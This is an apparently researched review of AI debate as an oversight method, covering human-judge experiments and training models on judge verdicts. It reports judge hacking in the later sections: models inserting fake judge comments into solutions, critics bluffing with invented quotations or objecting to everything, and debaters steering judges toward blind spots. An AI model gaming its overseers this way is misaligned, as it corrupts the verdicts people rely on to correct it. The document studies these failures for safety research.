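Researchers at New York University tried to get the numbers that the physics debates had not produced. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, which is undated but mentions models released in spring 2024, describes two pilots with five people who had no programming experience and had worked on the hidden-story debates of Khan and colleagues. In each session the judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the function would produce. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, and in both the judge could use a search engine.

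| | Pilot 1 | Pilot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that argued | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Programming problems | Easy | Harder |
| Right after debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right after consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average probability given to the right answer after debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average probability given to the right answer after consultancy | 82% | 70% |

Judges reached the right verdict in 16 of 20 debates, which would be unlikely if they had been guessing, although the debates covered only eight questions. Consultancy did better, with 19 right verdicts out of 20. The author does not count this as a negative result for debate, although it looks bad for it.

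Consultancy was also a check on whether the experiment was valid. The researchers wanted to imitate an AI system that understands far more than the judge and can exploit the difference. If they had succeeded, a lone adviser defending a false answer should often have persuaded the judge. In the first pilot, judges gave the right answer an average probability of 80% when the adviser defended a false answer and 84% when the adviser told the truth, so there was almost no deception for an opponent to expose.

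One function counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I", and its input was "Hello world". The adviser who had to defend the wrong answer, 1, spoke of an "abstract evaluative condition" and a metaphorical reading of how the sentence began. The judge, who had asked repeatedly for a justification, took this reply as a sign that there was none.

The second pilot provides even less evidence about whether judges can resist an untruthful adviser. The reported averages (65.6% with a truthful adviser, 87.5% with an untruthful one, 70% overall) imply that only two of the ten advisers were untruthful.

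The models argued badly for falsehoods because their developers had trained them not to lie. GPT-4 Turbo stayed vague, and in one debate it conceded that its own answer was implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the right answer. Refusals were less common on harder questions, but the honest debater also made mistakes on those. The researchers gave the dishonest side a doctored record of the program's run, but this made little difference. They abandoned the project in that form.

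Another problem was that the judges did not stay ignorant of the subject. One wrote, "I was able to understand and solve the computation step by step myself". Both wrong debate verdicts in the first pilot involved the same function, which a non-programmer can work through using only subtraction and remainders once a debater has explained two symbols. The input is the number 8 with a base of 3, and the options are 22 and 222. As printed, the program writes down the remainder after dividing by 3, subtracts 3 and repeats until nothing is left. It goes from 8 to 5 to 2, writes a 2 each time, and returns 222. The other option, 22, is 8 written in base 3, which a programmer skimming the code might expect it to calculate.

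Sometimes the judge did not even need to know what the program did. Another question offered the outputs (4, 6) and [10, 2], and the last line of the function has round brackets, so anyone could choose correctly by matching the brackets.

Judges averaged between 0.8 and 2.3 searches per session, depending on the pilot and the format, and their searches were often poor. Some searched for a variable name, which is only a label the programmer made up. The author found this especially discouraging, because a liar could invent a false but consistent version of Python if the judge checked nothing. A reader commenting on the post suggests asking both debaters what to search for.

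### Ten little-known technologies

By 2026 better debaters were available, and Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept the answers of 507 after exclusions. These participants, in five groups, judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, exascale computing and pictures of black holes. They agreed not to look anything up.

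The researchers balanced the judges' starting beliefs. Each person first chose between a true and a false general statement about the topic, and if too many people chose the same one, a script removed some of those people at random. Starting accuracy therefore reflects the mixture the researchers chose and does not estimate what the public knows. The balance allowed them to count how often a debate corrected people and how often it misled them.

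Of the 92 people in the main debate group, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. This is strong evidence that people moved towards the truth (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests), but much weaker evidence that they ended up better than chance. If all 92 had answered by tossing a coin, the number of right answers would differ from 46 by 7 or more about 18% of the time.

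Two other groups help to settle this, because they read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with anyone.

| Group | People | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, later a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, later a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three combined | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

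With the groups combined, 190 of 324 people were right after the debate. Random guessing would produce a result at least that far from half only about 0.2% of the time, so the judges did beat chance, assuming that verdicts on the same topics are independent. The combined gain was 10 points, compared with 16 in the main group. The main group started lowest, and part of its larger gain may be because its starting score was low by chance.

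Accuracy in the consultancy group of 80 people fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change of two people. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did after a debate (58 to 68). By the standard of the code pilots this is a valid test, since the lone adviser misled about as many people as it helped. This group's final accuracy differed from the main debate group's by 9 points, which could easily happen by chance with groups of this size.

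It is less clear that the judges lacked understanding. In one pair of statements, the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, either released a record 59 megajoules of energy or failed to sustain any fusion at all. In another, the consultancy McKinsey expects either thousands of quantum computers by 2030 or only the first one. A layperson understands both pairs well enough to see the disagreement, but does not know which statement is true. Nobody could work that out by reasoning, and the debaters had no verified quotations to prove it.

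This resembles the coin that nobody reveals, where two opposite reports should leave the judge at 50%. The judges may have done better than that because they knew other relevant facts. In the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, the honest debater mentioned Concorde, which many people have heard of. The opponent replied that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist.

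The opponent gave that reply because the rules required each debater to argue in line with one of the general statements. The debater defending a false claim about policy therefore also had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed. A debater who could lie freely would have admitted that Concorde existed and disputed only the policy, so the lies in this experiment may have been easier to spot than the ones a debater would choose.

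The answer key is another weak point. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from sources such as NASA, but no expert in the fields checked them. One of the general statements they treat as true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

### Claims about COVID-19

The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had stronger beliefs and more background knowledge. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o argued both sides, with sources to cite, and the judges could question it between rounds. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it, across 448 debates, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

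The paper's headline improvements, 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Reading a debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The headline figures differ because the lone adviser in consultancy lowered accuracy among people with mainstream views (63.4% to 56.0%) and raised it among sceptics (59.3% to 64.3%). The 4.7-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

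Some sessions come closer to the case of a judge with no view. Before the debate, judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the paper reports separately on those who rated it 40 or less. They were right 76.7% of the time after a debate and 56.4% after a consultancy (p = 0.02). The published percentages and significance tests are consistent with a group of 60 debates, in which judges were right 34 times beforehand and 46 times afterwards. That is a gain of 20 percentage points from a starting accuracy close to guessing.

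This may be the most encouraging result for unsure judges, but these judges had lived through the pandemic and knew what a mask or a vaccine was. The researchers also formed this subgroup from the judges' answers. When Carro and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their own data, they found that judges with low initial confidence gained about 4 points more than the others, a difference too small to rule out chance.

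### How the opponent helped

The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, split the results of both studies by whether the judge was right at the start. The COVID-19 counts include only people with mainstream views, because sceptics behaved much the same with one adviser as with two.

| Claims | Format | Right at first, then wrong | Wrong at first, then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies | Lone adviser | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
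| Technologies | Debate, all three groups | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |
| COVID-19 | Lone adviser | 52 of 144 (36%) | 35 of 83 (42%) |
| COVID-19 | Debate | 20 of 149 (13%) | 36 of 83 (43%) |

Debates corrected mistaken judges about as often as a lone adviser did, even though the adviser argued for the wrong answer in about half of the sessions. Judges who began with the right answer were much less likely to abandon it in a debate, where someone defended it, than with a lone adviser.

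This protection is less useful to a judge who is guessing, because a guesser starts with the right answer only half the time, while someone who knows a little starts with it more often. For a guesser, the rates for the technology claims would give a final accuracy of about 59% after a debate and 49% after a consultancy, so the opponent still helps but leaves the judge wrong on many questions.

A lone adviser did not always persuade the judge, either. In the COVID-19 study, when the adviser argued against a judge's first answer, 75% of mistaken judges accepted the correction and 51% of correct judges abandoned their answer. Advisers were thus more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, even without a second debater, presumably because people could judge part of what they read.

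### Voting, discussion and confidence

Carro and colleagues tested majority voting after the fact by forming 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 31 groups before the debate and in 45 (62.5%) afterwards. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, so voting did roughly as well as expected. Weighting votes by confidence made the result right in only two more groups.

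An average over all the groups hides the effect of shared mistakes. In half of the groups, most members began with the false general belief. The majority vote in these groups was right 42% of the time after the debate, up from 19%, compared with 83% in the other groups.

Discussing the debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. Groups of two to four people discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed it with two language models, each assigned to defend one of the statements, went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could be due to chance, and their confidence also rose by 5 points.

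A developer might want to keep only the confident verdicts, which were more accurate in the technology study. The results were less favourable in the COVID-19 study, which used the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than saying 50% every time, and 0.335 after consultancies with a lone adviser, which is considerably worse.

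### Model judges are a poor substitute

Both studies repeated the experiment with language models as judges. On the technology claims, GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma-3-4B got worse, while three other commercial models showed no clear change. The models mostly knew the answers before any debate, with an average accuracy of about 80%, which weakens this test.

Carro and colleagues tried to make the models less knowledgeable by instructing them to hold a general belief, which was true for half the judges and false for the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50% to 60% after the debates, and GPT-4o's rose from 54% to 61%. But a model playing a mistaken person still has the facts, and the instructions also told it to change its answer if given sufficiently strong reasons. The researchers accept that some results may reflect how each model handled this conflict. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o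 playing the human participants was right 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than the participants themselves.

The accuracy of panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which may share errors, fell from 51% to 48% after a discussion, while that of panels that mixed different models and assigned personalities rose from 58% to 64%. When three copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

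### The judge these studies did not test

A direct test would need judges who lack the relevant concepts but hold no false beliefs, and debaters who can argue well for a false claim.

| Questions | What the judges lacked | Could a lone adviser mislead them? | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics puzzles | Concepts and skill | Not reported | Not reported |
| Short programs | Concepts, at first | Rarely | 16 of 20 |
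| Little-known technologies | Facts | Often | 58.6% |
| COVID-19 claims | Facts and some expertise | Often | 70.1% |

The physics judges lacked the relevant concepts, but nobody published their scores. The non-programmers also lacked concepts at first, though some learned enough to trace the code, and the liars they faced were barely able to lie. In the two studies with capable liars, the judges could understand the claims, and many started with a belief that favoured one answer. Carro and colleagues made everyone choose an answer before the debate, so people with no opinion were counted as right or wrong at random, and the averages don't show their results separately.

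Researchers could easily close some of these gaps. They could let participants say they have no idea, and analyse those participants' results separately. They could ask participants to explain the key terms before and after the debate, to find out who had learned enough to check the answer. They could also give a separate group unlimited time with each question and keep only the questions on which that group does no better than guessing.

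Getting debaters who lie well is harder. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* suggests training models to mislead, or using models that have not been trained to avoid it. Claude Opus 4.5 was persuasive enough to mislead people about fusion and black holes in 100-word statements that anyone can read. But a false argument about functors would have to convince the judge while an honest opponent tries to teach them what a functor is.

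The debaters also argued for falsehoods that the researchers had written in advance. Carro and colleagues point out that their results therefore describe the average case and do not show how judges would do against the most persuasive falsehood a debater could find.

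## Training a model on verdicts nobody can check

In the experiments with human judges, researchers wrote the false claims and debaters defended them. But a model in training chooses its own claims and learns to repeat whatever the judge accepts, so the judge's average accuracy matters less than whether true answers win more often than the most successful false ones.

### When a small advantage is enough

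Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. The judge accepts true answers with probability a, and false answers of a given kind with probability b. One kind might appeal to an authority, and another might contain an arithmetic error. Training favours the truth if a is greater than b for every kind of false answer the model can find.

Training can work even when the difference between a and b is small. In a common idealisation, one unit of training multiplies the odds of a true answer over a false one by e^(a − b). To go from giving the true answer 1% of the time to 99%, a model has to multiply those odds by 9,801, which takes ln(9,801) / (a − b) units. That is about 10 units if the judge accepts 95% of true answers and 5% of false ones, and about 92 if the judge accepts 55% and 45%. A judge only slightly better than chance therefore trains the model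 to the same result, but takes nine times as long. Real training is noisier, which could obscure a very small difference.

### How one trick can undo an accurate judge

The same arithmetic is a problem for a judge with high average accuracy. Suppose an untrained model gives true answers 60% of the time, ordinary wrong answers 39% of the time, and wrong answers containing a particular trick 1% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of the true answers, 8% of the ordinary wrong answers, and 99% of the wrong answers containing the trick.

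| Units of training | True answers | Answers with the trick | Average reward | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 0.58 | 90% |
| 10 | 96% | 4% | 0.90 | 86% |
| 50 | 40% | 60% | 0.95 | 37% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |

Training first removes the ordinary mistakes, so the model improves. The model then slowly comes to rely on the trick, because it earns 9 points more than telling the truth. The reward rises throughout, so someone who sees only the reward would think training was going well.

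The trick being rare at first helps surprisingly little. With a starting rate of 1%, it becomes as common as the truth after about 45 units, compared with about 148 units if it starts at one in a million. A real training run might never produce something so rare, but it can also reach a trick gradually, through answers that each contain a little more of it.

The detective debates of Liu and colleagues show how average accuracy can hide such a weakness. Manipulation barely changed the judges' overall accuracy, but the judges did worse when the false side used it. A model trained on their verdicts would learn to use manipulation every time it argued for the false side.

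### The advantage that debate has to create

Under direct evaluation, a judge who does not understand the question will accept a true and a false answer equally often if they read equally well. In practice they may not read equally well, and the false answer has an advantage because it can include any claim. When the truth is complicated, a simple false answer is likely to be the most appealing.

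In debate, the difference between a and b therefore has to come from the critic. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 60% of false answers and 50% of true ones. The judge then accepts 50% of true answers (a) and 40% of false ones (b), so training favours true answers. But if the critic is equally persuasive against both, a and b fall together and the debate adds nothing. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, successful critics lowered b and left a roughly unchanged, but the judges could check most of what the critics said.

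### Mathematics with a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported the most direct test so far of whether debate keeps a judge useful during training. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same during training. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate condition, it also read a critique. The same model learned to write both the solutions and the critiques. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

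They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It can be written in terms of a and b:

MCC = (a − b) × √(t(1 − t) / (v(1 − v))),

where t is the share of answers that are true and v is the share the judge accepts. Here b is an average over the false answers the model currently gives, so it rises as the model moves towards the ones that fool the judge.

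Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, as in the invented example above. With a critic, the MCC took much longer to fall and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on known answers. The gain at the peak is only 2 points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important. They estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but say this is overconfident because the estimate treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

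The baseline model used crude tricks, inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments, and by 60%, nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model trained with a critic did not develop these tricks, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

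The critics had to be restrained too. In early runs without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge preferred length. Word limits stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

Instructions had little lasting effect. One version of the critic's instructions asked it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because conceding lost it the reward. When the researchers told the model to give wrong answers, training on the judge's verdicts overrode the instruction, and the model reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one that was merely told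 to.

### How ignorant the judge was

Working alone, this judge solved about two thirds of the problems (65.6% of those used for training and 66.7% of the rest). It therefore accepted true answers more often than false ones from the start. Debate preserved that advantage, but the experiment does not show that debate can create it in a judge that lacks it.

The judge also needed some independent ability, because it had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. Even after the critic exposed a flaw, the judge might have to work out the answer itself, which is much harder than confirming the flaw.

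The experiment with a weakened judge comes closer to testing a judge who lacks skill. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems alone. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the other side had misread the question. Letting the other side reply made the judge pay more attention to the mathematics and made up for much of the judge's weakness. But a judge can expose an invented quotation by checking the solution, without doing any mathematics, while a bluff about a technical term would be harder to expose.

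In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to the judge. They trained a critic on known answers in two ways. It learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge too hard to persuade.

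### Critics that object to everything

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier competition problems and got a less reassuring result. In their *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, copies of Qwen3-30B debated before a much smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The accuracy of the proposed solutions rose during training and ended above that of a model trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, but below that of a model trained on known answers. These results come from a single run of each method.

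The judge, however, got worse. In the longer version of the debate, it rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. The critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. A stronger judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

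The solutions improved even though the judge deteriorated, and the model with a and b shows how both can happen. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of true answers and 50% of false ones, and later accepts only 40% and 5%. If 80% of the answers are true, the judge's accuracy drops from 82% to 51%. But the gap between the acceptance rates for true and false answers only shrinks from 40 percentage points to 35, so training still favours true answers. It would stop favouring them only if the judge came to accept true and false answers equally often, for example by rejecting everything.

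A developer who wants only the trained proposer might accept this. But the same process could reduce the advantage to zero or reverse it, and the developer could not tell from the average reward which had happened. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They do not know whether these changes would solve the problem or only lead critics to subtler tricks. Penalising spurious objections also requires somebody to recognise them, which a judge who does not understand the question cannot do.

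The two studies differ in too many ways to say why one judge held up and the other did not. The critic also had the last word in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, so that cannot be the whole explanation. It used stricter word limits, a more capable judge and harder problems. Kenton and colleagues also point out that Wells and colleagues' starting model had already nearly mastered its problems, and that its limited reasoning length made it artificially weak.

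### Does the critic need training?

Training debaters can also make a judge more accurate when the judge mainly lacks facts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate questions about stories the judge could not see. An earlier attempt at Anthropic, described in its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had not raised judges' accuracy significantly. Arnesen and colleagues expected better debaters to produce better verdicts as long as their skill at refuting arguments grows along with their skill at making them. The two skills plausibly grow together when refuting an argument means quoting the right passage, but this is less clear when the judge cannot tell whether a refutation succeeds.

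A cheaper way to study such pressure is to generate many answers and keep the one the judge likes best. Arcadia Alignment did this in *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026) for 28 questions involving programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500.

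On the programming questions, choosing the judge's favourite from a larger set of solutions raised the approval rate but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critic reversed this. Using the most damaging critique instead of a typical one made no measurable difference. Replies from the proposer helped with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

This seems to conflict with early tests by Kenton and colleagues, in which adding a critic that was not trained alongside the proposer did not improve results. One possible reason is that selection only chooses among answers the model already gives, while training can teach it new behaviour. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its method handles each question separately, so it cannot find a trick that works on every question. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training finds such tricks most easily. When they used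 only a fifth of the training problems, the baseline model began hacking the judge sooner. They suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across problems, whereas mathematical skill has to be learned for each type of problem.

### Steering towards the judge's blind spots

Debaters also influence which questions reach the judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) explains why a low human error rate is therefore not enough. If people are wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, debaters could still learn to end every debate on a question from that 1%.

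The judge who lacks a concept is an extreme case. A layperson might get half of all category theory questions wrong and still have an excellent overall error rate, because such questions almost never come up in everyday life. That overall rate is a poor guide to how the same person would judge a debate about functors, where such questions always come up.

UK AISI sketches a possible defence, in which Bob may overrule the human judge on a small share of questions. He first marks the questions he thinks people get wrong, and a random sample of ordinary questions is used to check that he has not marked too many. If a marked question comes up in the debate, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. Alice wins only if her argument still holds with Bob's answers, so an argument that depends on a few unreliable human judgments will fail.

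One reader of the proposal pointed out a drawback of this defence. Bob's allowance may cover every question relevant to a specialised topic. For example, if he can overrule 1% of ordinary questions, he can overrule every question about functors in computer science, and no true answer about them can win. This is safer than letting lies through, but it leaves the judge with no answer on the subjects where they most need help.

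### Juries

Another proposed defence is to use several judges. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on overseeing more capable agents, Voudouris argues that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots and offers juries as a partial remedy. Juries help if their members make different mistakes, but can make matters worse if they share a bias.

The table shows how often a majority of 101 independent jurors would accept an answer, given how often each juror would.

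| One juror accepts the truth | One juror accepts the falsehood | Majority accepts the truth | Majority accepts the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 84% | 16% |
| 55% | 65% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 60% | Almost 100% | 98% |

In the first row, the jury increases a 10-point lead to almost 70 points. In the second, the falsehood is already ahead and the jury widens its lead. The danger in the third row is less obvious. Most jurors accept both answers, so the majority almost always does too, and a 35-point lead shrinks to 2. Rewarding the model by its share of the votes instead of the majority decision would keep the full 35 points.

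Diversity matters because a trick that completely fools one judge may fool only a third of a mixed jury. If a true answer gets 90% of the jury's votes, the model gets more reward for that answer than for the trick. But jurors who lack the same concept will probably fall for the same tricks, and if the jury has a hundred laypeople and one mathematician, the laypeople would outvote the mathematician.

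*SLMJury* (2026) shows how shared mistakes limit juries of small language models. The best jury of three was right in 89.61% of cases, only 0.06 points more often than the best single judge. The study gives a formula for how much the error of a panel of K judges varies:

variance = ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K,

where ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges reduces this variance no further than two independent judges would. Averaging also does nothing about an error that all the judges make.

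The evidence for people is somewhat better, since voting helped the judges of little-known technologies about as much as it would if their mistakes were independent. Discussion among jurors is riskier. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues found that a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while one with the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, a lone judge abandoned a right answer 19% of the time and corrected a wrong one 26% of the time, although with three judges this reversal could be due to chance.

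A jury might also resist ordinary falsehoods but be fooled by one that a debater found by searching for something all the jurors would believe. Carro and colleagues cite Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), who argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that the worst claim a debater could reach is what matters.

### Knowing when to stop

In the invented example, the best time to stop training is after about 6.5 units, when almost 97% of answers are true. To find that point, somebody has to count the true answers. On questions nobody can answer, a developer sees only the reward, so training for 50 units looks better, and training for 100 looks better still.

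Kenton and colleagues therefore see lasting accuracy as debate's main practical benefit, because stopping training too late does little harm if accuracy stays near its peak. But they needed the correct answers to see that it stayed there. A developer working without the answers, on another subject and with another judge, would have to trust that training was following the same course.

In a footnote, Wells and colleagues suggest mixing in questions with known answers as a check. This should catch tricks that work on any question, such as pretending to be the judge. It would miss a trick that works only when the judge cannot check the answer, because the judge would see through it on the test questions. The model might then learn to be honest on questions people can check and persuasive on the rest.

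Asking a stronger model to mark the answers is not a safe substitute. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of judges that reason before deciding, then had a separate "gold-standard" judge evaluate the results. The trained models scored well by learning to produce adversarial outputs, which also earned high scores on a common benchmark marked by another model. A developer relying on either score would have concluded that training had succeeded.

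A change in the judge's behaviour, such as much shorter evaluations, might be a warning sign, but shorter evaluations do not by themselves show that a model is hacking its judge. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the weakened judge's evaluations became shorter under every method, including the one that kept accuracy high.

### From known answers to unknown ones

Moving from sandwiching tests, which use questions that experts can answer, to questions that nobody can answer involves several assumptions.

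If a judge correctly rejects 300 randomly chosen false answers in a row, developers can be 95% confident that the judge accepts fewer than 1% of such answers. But training may still lead the model to find and repeat the false answers that the judge accepts. A better test would be to train debaters to win with false answers and measure how often they succeed. Even then, a more capable model might find a trick that the test debaters missed.

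The judge must also lack the same kind of knowledge in both settings. A non-expert in a sandwiching test may not know the answer but can understand the question, while a judge facing a question beyond any expert may lack concepts that nobody has. Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, whereas the gap between people and a superhuman system may lead to different kinds of failure. They add that developers may in practice use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make their experiment more realistic.

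The subject of the question also matters. A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, and an objection often points to something definite, such as an input that crashes a program. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to recognise persuasive but unsound arguments where no such check exists. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend beyond tasks a computer can check.

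Developers can reduce some of this uncertainty by having a team of experts spend much longer on a sample of the questions that reached the judge, which debates record. In the discussion of UK AISI's proposal, a reader asked how anyone could measure human error without knowing the right answers, and this was one of the two answers given. It works only where more time or expertise brings people closer to the truth. The other answer was to make the method as strict as possible without preventing useful work, which bases the level of caution on what developers can tolerate rather than on what is safe.

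### What a safety case asks of the judge

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one based on debate and summarise it in two steps. First, debate, together with guarantees about exploration, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input, would make the reward favour the right behaviour. Continued training during use would then keep the system behaving that way well enough for settings where the stakes of any single decision are low.

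The judge matters at nearly every point:

- Exploration means that training has to try the honest answers and the objections that would expose false ones. A judge who does not recognise a good objection gives the critic no reason to repeat it.
- Solving the problem of obfuscated arguments still leaves people to judge the final sub-claims.
- Good human input means that those judgments are reliable on the questions debaters choose to ask. UK AISI describes systematic human error as a weak point in this safety case.
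- Continued training requires good verdicts for as long as the system is in use, including on new subjects and against new tricks.

The safety case therefore assumes a judge who may be unable to assess the whole answer but can assess the parts. Wells and colleagues see a similar limit in their own plans. They expect developers to use the most capable available model as the judge and train it on human verdicts, but they think this can justify confidence only on tasks where people can judge the final claims. On other tasks, developers would have to hope that the judge's good behavior carries over.

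Restricting the system to low-stakes decisions makes the requirement easier to meet. If no single decision can do serious harm, a system that is honest 99% of the time may be good enough, and later training can correct some of the remaining errors. A judge with a modest but dependable preference for the truth could in principle train such a system. If one false answer could be disastrous, developers would need to know that the system will not give it, and they cannot establish that from a high reward or a good average.
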